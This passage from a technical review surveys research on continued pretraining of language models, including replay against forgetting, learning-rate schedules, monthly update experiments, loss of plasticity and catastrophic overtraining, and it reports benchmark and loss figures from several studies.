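Completing the learning-rate cycle does not prevent forgetting, the rise in loss on old data as a model learns from new data. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old data into the new training data. Ibrahim and colleagues replaced new tokens with replayed ones, so replay required no extra compute. They compared the updated models with models trained from random weights on both datasets together, and repeated the English update with a 9.6-billion-parameter model.

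| Model and new data | Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million weights, SlimPajama | Updated, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | Updated, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | Retrained on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 405 million weights, German | Updated, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | Updated, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | Retrained on both | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
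| 9.6 billion weights, SlimPajama | Updated, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | Updated, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | Retrained on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

With replay, the average loss came within 0.02 of full retraining in all three cases. The English update took 300 billion tokens, compared with 600 billion for retraining, and the German update took 200 billion, compared with 500 billion. These savings apply only if the developer already has the base model. Although the averages are close, the updated models are better than the retrained ones on the new data and worse on the old. More replay shifts this balance toward the old data. With 50% replay, the smaller English model had a loss of 2.16 on the Pile and 2.54 on SlimPajama, almost the same as the retrained model.

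These runs show no sign that earlier training made later training worse. Without replay, the smaller updated model reached a loss of 2.50 on SlimPajama, compared with 2.53 for a model trained from random weights on SlimPajama alone. On German, the figures were 1.11 and 1.17. This is the opposite of the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in their smallest models. But the base had been trained on only 300 billion tokens, which is little by current standards, so the result can't be extended to bases trained on trillions.

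Benchmark results mostly matched the losses. The larger updated model averaged 47.7% with replay, and the retrained one 48.0%. The exception was MMLU, where the updated model scored 28.8%, barely above guessing, and the retrained one 37.8%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that limited training data was responsible. They ran each experiment only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

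### Avoiding the restart

If re-warming the learning rate harms the model, a developer can try to keep the rate from falling so low that it has to be raised again. Ibrahim and colleagues tested schedules that warm up once, cool down to a moderate rate and then hold it constant while new data keep arriving. Whenever the developer wants a finished model, they train a copy of the weights briefly while lowering the learning rate steeply. The next update starts from the weights saved before that decay.

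Ibrahim and colleagues tested a constant learning rate on three successive 100-billion-token portions of SlimPajama. The losses were similar to those of a model that re-warmed and re-decayed the rate for each portion. The main benefit was that nobody had to fix the length of a round in advance. This was a mild test, with three updates, a small model and no change in the kind of data. They warned that a constant rate might do worse over a longer run.

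Yano and colleagues found that models trained at a constant learning rate still do better after fine-tuning when mid-training comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Even among models whose rate had decayed in pretraining, those mid-trained at a constant rate scored higher than those whose rate decayed again, both before and after fine-tuning.

Averaging the weights over many steps is another alternative to decay, because it cancels much of the fluctuation that a high learning rate causes. The evidence on averaging over many updates comes from the monthly experiments described below.

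### When re-warming makes things worse

Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about re-warming in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, where every form of warm-up they tried reduced the scores. Their base model was much more heavily trained, with 15 billion weights trained on 8 trillion tokens. Their best schedule started at the final learning rate of pretraining, 0.000045, and lowered it to a hundredth of that.

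Differences in data, training length and learning-rate schedule help reconcile the two results. Almost all of Parmar and colleagues' data came from the original pretraining set, with only 2.8 billion tokens of new question-and-answer text, so the base model did not have to adapt far. Most of their test rounds lasted 300 billion tokens, less than 4% of what the base had already seen, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' English update was as long as the original training. In the low-rate runs, Ibrahim and colleagues held the rate constant, so their model did not benefit from further decay, while Parmar and colleagues lowered it almost to zero.

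They then ran their recipe at three lengths and averaged the scores on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, programming, and mathematics in three languages.

| Added tokens | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 59.3 |
| 100 billion | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 300 billion | 56.1 | 63.8 |
| 1 trillion | 56.8 | 65.3 |

The gains seem to be approaching a plateau. The first 100 billion tokens added 6.1 points, and going from 300 billion to 1 trillion added only 0.7. But part of the first gain could happen only once. When Parmar and colleagues trained for 300 billion tokens on the old mixture alone and let the learning rate fall to zero, the average rose from 48.9 to 51.5. Some of that gain probably came from the decay, because pretraining had stopped at a tenth of its peak learning rate. The question-and-answer text may also have helped the model express knowledge it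 already had, as they intended.

After the first jump, the average rose by about 0.7 points per doubling of the added tokens up to 300 billion, but by only about 0.4 per doubling from there to 1 trillion. The gain on MMLU instead grew, from about 0.5 points per doubling in the first interval to about 0.9 in the second. With so few runs, both trends are uncertain, but MMLU scores did not plateau.

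Parmar and colleagues suspected that the average was improving more slowly because the longest run repeated the same documents many times. They searched the old data for the documents most similar to the question-and-answer examples and used the resulting 60 billion tokens in the last part of another 1-trillion-token run. The average rose from 56.8 to 57.9, more than the previous 700 billion tokens had added. At least some of the slowdown therefore came from the data and not from the base model.

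The timing of the data mattered even more. The runs of 300 billion tokens differed in when the model switched from mostly old data to a mixture with more question-and-answer text. The final average was 56.1 when the switch came after the learning rate had fallen to a fifth of its starting value, 54.6 when it came at a fiftieth, and 52.8 when the model trained on the new mixture from the start. That last run gained 3.9 points over the base, compared with 7.2 for the best of the three.

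### Predicting the learning rate and choosing the data

Trying many settings on a large base model takes a lot of compute. In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026) predict good settings from small models. At the Chinese company Meituan, they trained models of 100 million and 500 million weights on the new data, with nine combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of text sequences used for each update to the weights). For each level of loss, they found the combination that reached it with the least compute. As compute grew, the best learning rate fell and the best batch size rose.

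To apply this to an existing base, they first measure its loss on the new data, L_init. They then ask how much compute a model starting from random weights would need to reach the same loss:

C_pre = (a / (L_init − L0))^(1/γ)

L0, a and γ come from the curve of loss against compute. Zhou and colleagues call C_pre the *equivalent pre-training compute*. They add it to the compute planned for the new stage and read off the best settings for the total. The method counts earlier training only as a benefit and doesn't account for any harm to later learning.

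They tested it on a base model with 8 billion weights that had seen 6 trillion tokens, using 55 billion new tokens of general text, mathematics and code. The equivalent compute was a third of the compute planned for the new stage. The original pretraining had used about 400 times this equivalent, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The equivalent seems too low to be a measure of what the base had learned, since 82% of the new data was general text. It may still be useful for choosing the learning rate.

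The predicted settings averaged 51.3 over nine benchmarks, while a learning rate ten times higher averaged 47.6. On a second base, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, a rate five times too high lowered the average from 57.9 to 50.8. An error of this size could easily make a useful round of training look harmful. Smaller errors mattered much less. For the 8-billion-weight base, the other settings tested were all within 0.3 points of the best. Counting the full original compute instead of the equivalent lowered the score by only 0.2 points, while ignoring the earlier training lowered it by 0.9. The method is mainly useful for avoiding large mistakes, and it takes 8% of the compute needed to test nine settings on the full model.

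The choice of new data can also follow from the state of the base. Text that a model already predicts well has little left to teach it, and text with very high perplexity may be noise. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law*, built this idea into a formula:

L = E + K / (μ^p · σ^q · D^α)

Here μ is the base model's average perplexity on the chosen texts, σ is the spread of those perplexities, and D is the amount of data. The exponent p depends on σ, and q depends on μ, because a wide spread helps when the average is low and hurts when it is high. They fitted the formula on subsets of a biomedical collection, found the average and spread with the lowest predicted loss, and assembled a training set with those values.

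They then trained Qwen3-14B, an open base model, on different selections. The model averaged 69.3 on ten medical tests before this training. Random selection raised the average to 71.3, low-perplexity text to 71.2, high-perplexity text to 70.6 and the selection guided by the formula to 72.5. The formula's lead over random selection is less reliable than it looks, because two of the ten tests account for most of it. On one of them, the score was 57.89% with random selection and 63.16% with the formula, which matches 11 and 12 correct answers out of 19, so a single question may account for almost half of the lead.

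A developer who updates a model repeatedly would have to remeasure the perplexities before each round, because texts that were once moderately difficult become easy. *When to Review* (2026) applies a similar idea to replay. It schedules old examples like flashcards, repeating an example sooner if the model's perplexity on it is high and later if the model still predicts it confidently. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that changes the balance of old and new data during training. In its experiments, the learning rate stays constant until a comparison run without replay stops improving on the new data, and is then lowered. The new method and the fixed-replay runs use the same learning-rate schedule and number of tokens, so that a difference in learning rate can't be mistaken for an effect of replay.

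### A hundred and thirteen monthly updates

None of these experiments went beyond a few rounds. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple and the University of Washington, updated models 113 times. It used 114 monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, dated May 2013 to July 2024. The team first trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the earliest month, then on the later months in order. One set of runs used about 1 billion tokens a month, bringing the total to 220 billion, and another used about 2.9 billion a month, bringing the total to 440 billion.

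For comparison, Li and colleagues trained seven models from random weights, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on all the months available at its cutoff. Each model was trained on as many tokens as the smaller updating run had used by that date, for a total of 1.16 trillion across the seven. They scored this retrained series on each month using the most recent model at that date.

They measured every model by its *regret*, which is its loss on a month's held-out text minus the loss of the last retrained model, from July 2024, on the same text. A negative regret means the model did better than that retrained model. They averaged regret separately over the newest month each model had seen and over all earlier months. They also tested the final models on CORE, a set of 22 general tasks that do not change over time.

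The best learning rate again depended on the size of a round. The best monthly peak was 0.0001, thirty times lower than the peak of the original training, and higher peaks made everything worse. Li and colleagues attribute the difference from Ibrahim and colleagues' advice to their own rounds being smaller and more frequent. They also tried lowering the peak each month, which reduced forgetting but made the model learn new months' data more slowly.

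| Method | Total tokens | Regret, earlier months | Regret, newest month | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same peak every month, no replay | 220 billion | 0.072 | 0.027 | 48.5 |
| Same peak every month, no replay | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 49.6 |
| Falling peak, half replay | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 | 49.2 |
| Falling peak, half replay | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 49.3 |
| Retrained every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 50.6 |

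### A plateau that replay removed

Without replay, training on three times as many tokens a month improved the models on the newest month but made them worse on earlier ones. Li and colleagues also tracked the loss over all months together, and on that measure the models without replay stopped improving. When half of each round was reserved for old data, more tokens improved both measures. The plateau over all months therefore came from forgetting, not from model size or a lack of useful data. The 1-billion-weight models forgot somewhat more than the larger ones, but replay helped them in the same way.

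Two other methods helped much less than replay. At the larger budget, plain monthly training had a regret of 0.082 on earlier months. Schedule-Free, an optimizer that averages the weights instead of following a planned learning-rate decay, lowered this slightly to 0.063. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for older data, lowered it to 0.055.

Too much replay also slowed learning. In one version, every month so far received an equal share of each round, so by the hundredth month only 1% of the tokens were new. At the larger budget and with the same peak learning rate every month, this version had a regret of 0.044 on the newest month, compared with 0.007 for half replay. A falling peak rate has a similar effect, because it leaves the rate close to its minimum in most rounds. Under either rule, the model would learn less and less from each new month,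 partly because of the rule itself.

On CORE, however, the model scored 48.5 after its first month of data and still scored 48.5 after 113 updates without replay at the smaller budget. Those updates covered eleven years of new data and doubled its total training. The size of the model was not the limit, because a model of the same size trained from random weights on the same number of tokens scored 50.6. Li and colleagues suggest that the model trained from scratch benefited from access to all the data at once, or that the updated ones suffered from starting with so much text from a single month.

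### The compute saved, and where updating fell behind

The best updating recipe matched the retrained series on earlier months and beat it on the newest ones, using 440 billion tokens compared with the series' 1.16 trillion. The main claim in *TiC-LM*, that updating needs 2.6 times less compute, comes from this comparison.

Updating saves compute only if a developer wants a current model throughout the eleven years. The retrained models get up to two years out of date before the next one is trained, which raises their regret on new months. By the end, the updated model had also been trained on twice as many tokens as the last retrained one, and when Li and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens, the retrained ones were still ahead. A developer who needed only one model, in July 2024, would have used less compute by training it from scratch on 220 billion tokens.

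On more specialised text, the result depended on how quickly the subject changes. The next table gives each model's regret at the larger budget on text from around that model's date. The Wikipedia figures cover only proper nouns in passages that had changed, and the StackOverflow and mathematics figures cover accepted answers on question-and-answer sites.

| Text | Same peak, no replay | Falling peak, half replay | Retrained every two years |
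|---|---|---|---|
| Changed Wikipedia passages | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| StackOverflow (programming) | 0.045 | 0.074 | 0.056 |
| Manual for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
| Mathematics | 0.030 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| Manual for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.008 |

PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning, came out in 2016, so the oldest snapshots contain nothing about it and replaying them wastes tokens. NumPy, a library for numerical work, is much older and features most in the early snapshots. Without replay, the models improved on NumPy until about 2016 and then gradually lost what they had learned. On PyTorch, updating worked better than retraining, so a developer who tested only one of the libraries would have reached a different conclusion depending on which it was. No method that Li and colleagues tried beat retraining on every test.

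### More updates or more tokens?

In the study, more tokens still helped. Both token budgets used 113 updates, and with half replay the larger token budget gave lower regret on both old and new months. It is harder to tell whether the number of updates made the gains shrink, because the updates, the tokens and the age of the oldest data all increase together within each run. A slowdown late in the run could come from any of them.

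One result from Li and colleagues shows that problems can build up over a long series of updates. They chose their learning rates using only the first ten months, as a real developer would have to. Over those months, a peak rate of 0.0001 caused slightly less forgetting than a peak of 0.00003. Over all the months, it caused more, with a regret of 0.072 against 0.060 on earlier data. The number of updates may not be the cause, because the full series also involved more than ten times as much new data and covered a decade of changes to the web.

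The closest thing to a direct test is a run that started from the same May 2013 model and trained on the other 113 months mixed together. It scored 49.9 on CORE, while the best monthly runs at the two budgets scored 49.2 and 50.1. Splitting the training into monthly rounds therefore lowered the score by less than a point, if at all. But this comparison changes two things at once, because the mixed run also had every month available from the start.

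To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary only how often the learning rate rises and falls, while keeping the data, their order, the token count and the replay the same. They would also have to check whether the model's ability to learn from new data declines, as it does in some other networks after long sequences of tasks. Regret on the newest month does not measure that ability alone, because it also depends on what the model learned or forgot earlier.

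## Networks that learn worse after long training

Researchers can test whether earlier training has harmed a network's ability to learn by training that network and one with fresh random weights on the same task. In tests on small image classifiers, the previously trained network has often ended up performing worse than the fresh one. The evidence on language models is newer and more mixed, and much of it concerns how easily a model loses old abilities rather than how well it gains new ones.

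### Warm starts

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compares two ways of training image classifiers: training on a random half of a dataset and then continuing on the whole of it (a warm start), or training on the whole dataset from random weights. Both kinds of network fitted their training images as well as possible, so they differed only on new images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an 18-layer network classified 74.4% of new images correctly after a warm start and 78.0% from random weights. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%. The same network showed almost no gap on photographs of house numbers, an easier task. When images arrived 1,000 at a time and the network trained to convergence after each delivery, the gap widened as the data accumulated.

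Bad settings could explain such a result, so Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size in both stages. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took just as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so the first round of training was in effect lost. A developer who re-warms a base model enough to make it fully adaptable could also lose the benefit of its earlier training.

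The proposed remedy, *shrink and perturb*, multiplies every weight by a factor between 0 and 1 before each new round of training, then adds a little random noise. This closed the gap, and training was still faster than starting over.

These networks were trained on the same images hundreds of times, so a warm-started network had memorised half the dataset before it saw the rest. Language models see most of their text only once or a few times, so they have much less opportunity to memorise it. Ash and Adams say that their findings do not contradict the well-known benefits of pretraining when data for the new task are scarce.

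### Thousands of tasks in a row

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested sequences much longer than two rounds. One network was trained to distinguish two classes of photograph, such as cats and houses, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones. The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it did little better than a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates it did worse.

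In another experiment, the network learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time and kept training on all the old classes, so forgetting could not explain a decline in accuracy. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from random weights on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 classes it was 5% less accurate.

To look inside the networks, Dohare and colleagues used a cheaper problem based on images of handwritten digits. Each of 800 tasks scrambled the pixels in a new fixed order, and the network saw each image once per task. As its accuracy fell, three other things changed:

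- Up to 25% of the units (the network's artificial neurons) went dead, meaning that they output zero for every image. The weights leading into a dead unit receive no gradient and so cannot change.
- The average size of the weights kept growing. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows learning.
- The *effective rank* of the hidden layers fell, meaning that many units had become nearly redundant.

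Effective rank measures how many independent directions a layer uses. If four directions contribute equally, the effective rank is 4. If one contributes 97% and the other three contribute 1% each, it is about 1.2, even though the layer still has four directions.

These signs do not fully explain the decline. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, left all three signs about the same as in ordinary training but made the decline worse. Adam, the optimizer whose variants are standard in language-model training, was especially harmful, with about 60% of units dead.

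Dohare and colleagues propose *continual backpropagation*, which resets units that contribute little. The method scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. It periodically gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset doesn't disturb what the network already computes. In the last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, the method replaced about one of 512 units every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. Shrink and perturb also helped on several of the problems, as did penalising large weights.

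### How closely this resembles a language model

These experiments bear a fairly loose resemblance to repeated mid-training. Scrambling the pixels makes most of what the network learned about shapes useless, and in the photograph tasks the two output labels change meaning with every pair. A language model predicts tokens from the same vocabulary throughout, and new text shares grammar, facts and styles of reasoning with the old. Developers also run a handful of mid-training rounds rather than thousands, and Dohare and colleagues note that the loss of learning ability may not occur over a small number of tasks.

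Other differences matter less than they seem to. The scrambled-digit networks got worse with only one pass through the data per task, so repetition cannot be the whole cause. Dead units are typical of one kind of activation function, but networks with five other kinds also got worse on a simpler problem. Larger networks declined less, but even the largest got somewhat worse. Dohare and colleagues did not extend the study to large language models because it would have cost too much.

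*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studies GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that store the vocabulary. The models were trained on a multilingual sequence that left out Vietnamese, then tested on how well they could learn it. Models of every size eventually learned it less well. The decline also appeared when the mixture of languages stayed constant, so abrupt changes of task are not necessary to cause it.

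Larger models could train for longer before they began to learn worse, but this training length grew more slowly than model size. If that pattern continues, a developer who increases training tokens in proportion to the number of weights would eventually reach the point where the model learns worse. But the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and extrapolating to models a thousand times larger is a guess.

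*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) found less damage in a smaller test. It trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, programming and general question answering in turn, with 20 passes through each dataset. The later tasks became only mildly harder to fit. Three tasks are far too few to test for the kind of decline that Dohare and colleagues saw, but three is a realistic number of successive training stages for a developer.

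### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuned models

The best-known evidence for a reversal in a real language model comes from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, and fine-tuned each one on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations used to train assistants. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best result on that task.

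Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its scores were roughly level with those of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this decline *catastrophic overtraining*.

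The result depended on the task. When the same checkpoints were trained to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the scores on those questions. The damage appeared on other tests, such as PIQA, which measures everyday physical reasoning. The reversal did not appear in OLMo-7B, which also had up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

Model size might explain that difference. OLMo-1B began to get worse at about 2,500 tokens per weight, whereas OLMo-7B was trained on only about 430 per weight. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, a model with 7 billion weights would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach that point. Llama 3 8B was trained on a similar scale, with 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. But the OLMo results don't show that the ratio determines when the decline begins.

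The checkpoints also came from a single run whose learning rate was falling, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in the number of training tokens. To remove this problem, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 million to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They fine-tuned the 30-million-weight models on six datasets, again with the best learning rate for each. With enough pretraining, loss on the original web text after fine-tuning rose for four of the six datasets. Loss on the new task rose for only two, both classification tasks.

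Those two cases come closest to a real loss of learning ability in these experiments. In the other cases of harm, the model still learned the new task but lost more of its old knowledge. At 128 billion tokens, the 30-million-weight model had been trained on more than 4,000 tokens per weight, a ratio well above Llama 3 8B's.

### Why longer training can make a model fragile

Springer and colleagues also added random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning them. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had trained longer. Up to a point, longer-trained models still had a lower loss after the noise was added, because their loss was so much lower to begin with. Past that point, extra training increased the damage from noise more than it improved the original model. With more noise, this point came earlier in training.

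They reproduce the effect mathematically in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If *s* is the strength of the newest feature, *d* the width of the network and γ the size of the noise, learning that feature changes the loss after noise by at least:

(2dγ² − s) · s

If 2dγ² is 0.1, learning a feature of strength 0.5 can lower the noisy loss by up to 0.2, but learning one of strength 0.05 raises it by at least 0.0025. Each new feature adds a direction in which noise can raise the loss, and for the weak features learned late, this increase outweighs the benefit of learning them. A real language model has no such neat list of features, so the calculation shows that a reversal is possible but not when to expect one.

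Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation that fits fine-tuning better. The increase in loss on old data is roughly:

½ · (distance the weights move)² · (curvature in that direction)

If longer pretraining doubles the curvature, or sharpness, of the loss, fine-tuning that moves the weights the same distance causes twice as much forgetting. Moving them 30% less far causes about as much forgetting as before, because forgetting grows with the square of the distance and 0.7² is about a half. So whether longer pretraining does harm depends partly on whether the base model can learn its next task with smaller weight changes.

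This also means that catastrophic overtraining is nearly the opposite of the loss of plasticity in image networks. Dohare and colleagues' networks became too rigid to learn, whereas a fragile language model changes too easily. Liew and Kato found larger gradients in longer-trained bases, which fits a model that changes too easily better than one that is too rigid.

Watts and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Springer's, reproduced the growing fragility in new models of 20 million to 150 million weights. They fine-tuned each base at many learning rates and, among the runs that reached a given loss on the new task, picked the one that forgot least, which is a fairer comparison than using a single learning rate. Once the 60-million-weight base had passed a certain quality, further pretraining increased this minimum forgetting on code, mathematics and music data. The reversal is therefore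 not just the result of a badly chosen learning rate, at least in very small models with extreme amounts of training.

### Is the learning rate to blame?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion found in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) that the learning rate matters in both stages. They fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion weights at several rates and compared runs that had reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data. Runs with higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. A developer who reuses the old fine-tuning rate on a base model that was trained for longer could therefore blame the base model for damage that a lower rate would have reduced.

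The learning rate at the end of pretraining may matter even more. In theory, plain gradient descent at a learning rate η tends to keep the highest curvature, or sharpness, near 2/η, so a rate ten times lower lets the weights settle where the curvature is ten times higher. Language models use other optimizers, for which this rule is less certain. To check, Rofin and colleagues added noise to the weights of SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B checkpoints and estimated sharpness from how much the predictions changed. Both are open models that trained at a constant rate for most of the run. Sharpness stayed steady while the rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

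If the number of tokens alone made a model fragile, its fragility should have grown during the constant phase too. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the decay drives overtraining, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They measured loss on the fine-tuning examples, not on new ones, so their results do not show which rate gives the best finished model.

This explanation has to account for Springer and colleagues' small models, which became more fragile with more tokens even though their learning rates all decayed to zero. One possible reason is that the schedule lowered the rate gradually over the whole run, so a longer run also spent more steps at low rates. Watts and colleagues held the rate constant and decayed it late in training. Decaying over the last 5% of training gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than decaying over the last 20%, although 20% gave the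 lowest loss before fine-tuning. Researchers could separate the effect of more tokens from that of more steps at low rates by lengthening the constant phase while keeping the number of decay steps fixed.

If learning-rate decay is the main cause, the fragility is a property of the finished checkpoint rather than a result of the base model's whole training history. Repeated mid-training would then avoid most of it by using the constant-rate schedules that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, because each round starts from weights saved before any decay.

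### Keeping a base trainable

The simplest remedy is to leave out the learning-rate decay. In their longest experiment, Yano and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens, then on 500 billion more in mid-training. With a constant learning rate throughout, the model finished mid-training with a loss 0.055 higher than under the best alternative schedule, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.4 points higher than under any other. They tuned the fine-tuning rate separately for every base, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain this advantage. Across their schedules for the 1-billion-weight model, sharper bases tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71).

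Another option is to keep the decay but steer it towards flatter regions of the loss. Sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, but it roughly doubles the computation per step, so Watts and colleagues used it only in mid-training. They took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, once with this method and once with the usual optimizer. The sharpness-aware base scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, and the other scored 43.2. After fine-tuning on mathematical problems, the sharpness-aware base lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the other, and after instruction tuning it lost 35% less. The method did not help after fine-tuning on music data.

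Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, is the nearest equivalent to the penalty on large weights that helped the image networks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The usual value is 0.1. For models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, a value of 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. For a 1-billion-weight model pretrained on 140 tokens per weight, the best value was 0.3, although 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss (2.609, compared with 2.621).

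The best value therefore fell as training got longer, and Han and colleagues caution that in heavily overtrained models a lower pretraining loss may be worth more than extra plasticity. They measured plasticity by the final score on each task, which depends on what the base model already knew as well as on how well it learned. Stronger weight decay also lowered the rank of some of the matrices that control attention, whereas in the image networks a falling rank accompanied worse learning. The rank in the image networks was that of layer outputs, not attention weights, but the contrast is still a reason not to diagnose a language model with signs taken from small classifiers.

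### Flattening gains through four stages

Most of these studies go straight from pretraining to fine-tuning, but Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, add a mid-training stage in between. They pretrained models with 0.5 billion, 1 billion and 4 billion weights on up to 320 billion tokens of web text. They let the learning rate decay fully in every run, which avoids the differences in learning rate found between OLMo-1B's checkpoints.

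The base models' average score on general benchmarks rose more slowly after about 80 to 160 training tokens per weight. For the 1-billion-weight model, it rose from 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, or about 3 points per doubling. The next doubling added less than 1 point.

Each 1-billion-weight base then went through the same later stages: 42 billion tokens of mathematical text with 8 billion tokens of replay, fine-tuning on 100,000 worked problems, and reinforcement learning. The table gives the final scores in percent. The other subjects are code, logic, tables and common sense.

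| Test | 80 billion tokens of pretraining | 160 billion | 320 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one answer | 18.0 | 17.5 | 20.1 |
| Mathematics, majority of 16 answers | 21.4 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| Other subjects, one answer | 27.5 | 28.2 | 28.3 |
| Other subjects, majority of 16 answers | 31.0 | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| Other subjects, any of 16 answers correct | 65.3 | 64.9 | 62.6 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that pretraining beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per weight brings little benefit and can do harm. The table supports this only in part. The longest-trained base finished best on mathematics, the subject of the later stages, and declined by one to three points only in other subjects. So the longer-trained base learned mathematics at least as well, but it may have kept or transferred less of everything else, which resembles the fragility that Springer and colleagues describe. The declines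 also began after 160 tokens per weight, far earlier than in OLMo-1B, so no single threshold seems to apply to every model and test.

They also varied the length of the mid-training stage. With replay fixed at 8 billion tokens, accuracy on mathematics after fine-tuning rose from about 5% with 2 billion mathematical tokens to 12% with 32 billion, then levelled off at 42 billion. This is weak evidence of a plateau. Gains averaged less than 2 points per doubling over the four doublings from 2 to 32 billion tokens, and the increase to 42 billion is only about 0.4 of a doubling. At the same pace, it would have added about 0.7 points, which is too little to see clearly.

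### Evidence that longer pretraining still pays

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that longer pretraining remains useful after fine-tuning. It compares small models trained on a great deal of data with larger models trained on the compute-optimal amount, counting the cost of generating several answers to each question. The best overtrained models still outperformed the larger models after fine-tuning on three question-answering tasks, although fine-tuning somewhat weakened the case for overtraining. Because the models differ in size, the result does not show what happens when a developer keeps training one base model.

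*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) provides more direct evidence against a general loss of learning ability. In its experiments, models pretrained on more tokens improved faster during reinforcement learning, and the rate of improvement had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the token count. Watts and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning and compression and left open whether sharpness matters in the same way for reinforcement learning.

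### Telling a damaged base from a badly tuned stage

Suppose a base model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens performs worse after a mid-training round than an otherwise identical base pretrained on 5 trillion. Before attributing the gap to the longer pretraining, the developer would have to tune the learning rate, replay and length of the round separately for each base. If tuning closes the gap, the original settings caused it.

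If the gap remains, the next check is whether it appears on the old data or the new. If the longer-trained base matches the other on the new data but does worse on the old, it is fragile, and replay, smaller update steps or a flatter starting point may fix it. If it does worse on the new data at every setting, the problem is more serious. Extending the round would then show whether it is only learning more slowly or is heading for a higher final loss, as the smallest models of Hernandez and colleagues seemed to be.

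To test whether the harm is reversible, the developer could restart from weights saved before the last decay, or apply shrink and perturb. If the longer-trained base then catches up without losing its earlier abilities, the harm was reversible. If it catches up only after losing most of them, it is in the same position as Ash and Adams' warm-started networks, and training from scratch may be the better choice.

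Existing experiments cover only parts of this test. Watts and colleagues compared many fine-tuning learning rates in small models, but their runs used at most 10 million tokens and no replay of old data. Mid-training usually includes replay and runs to billions of tokens. Qi and colleagues used a realistic mid-training stage with replay, but their 1-billion-weight base models were pretrained on at most 320 tokens per weight, about a sixth of the ratio for Llama 3 8B.

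## Mid-training and reinforcement learning on one base: what each stage adds

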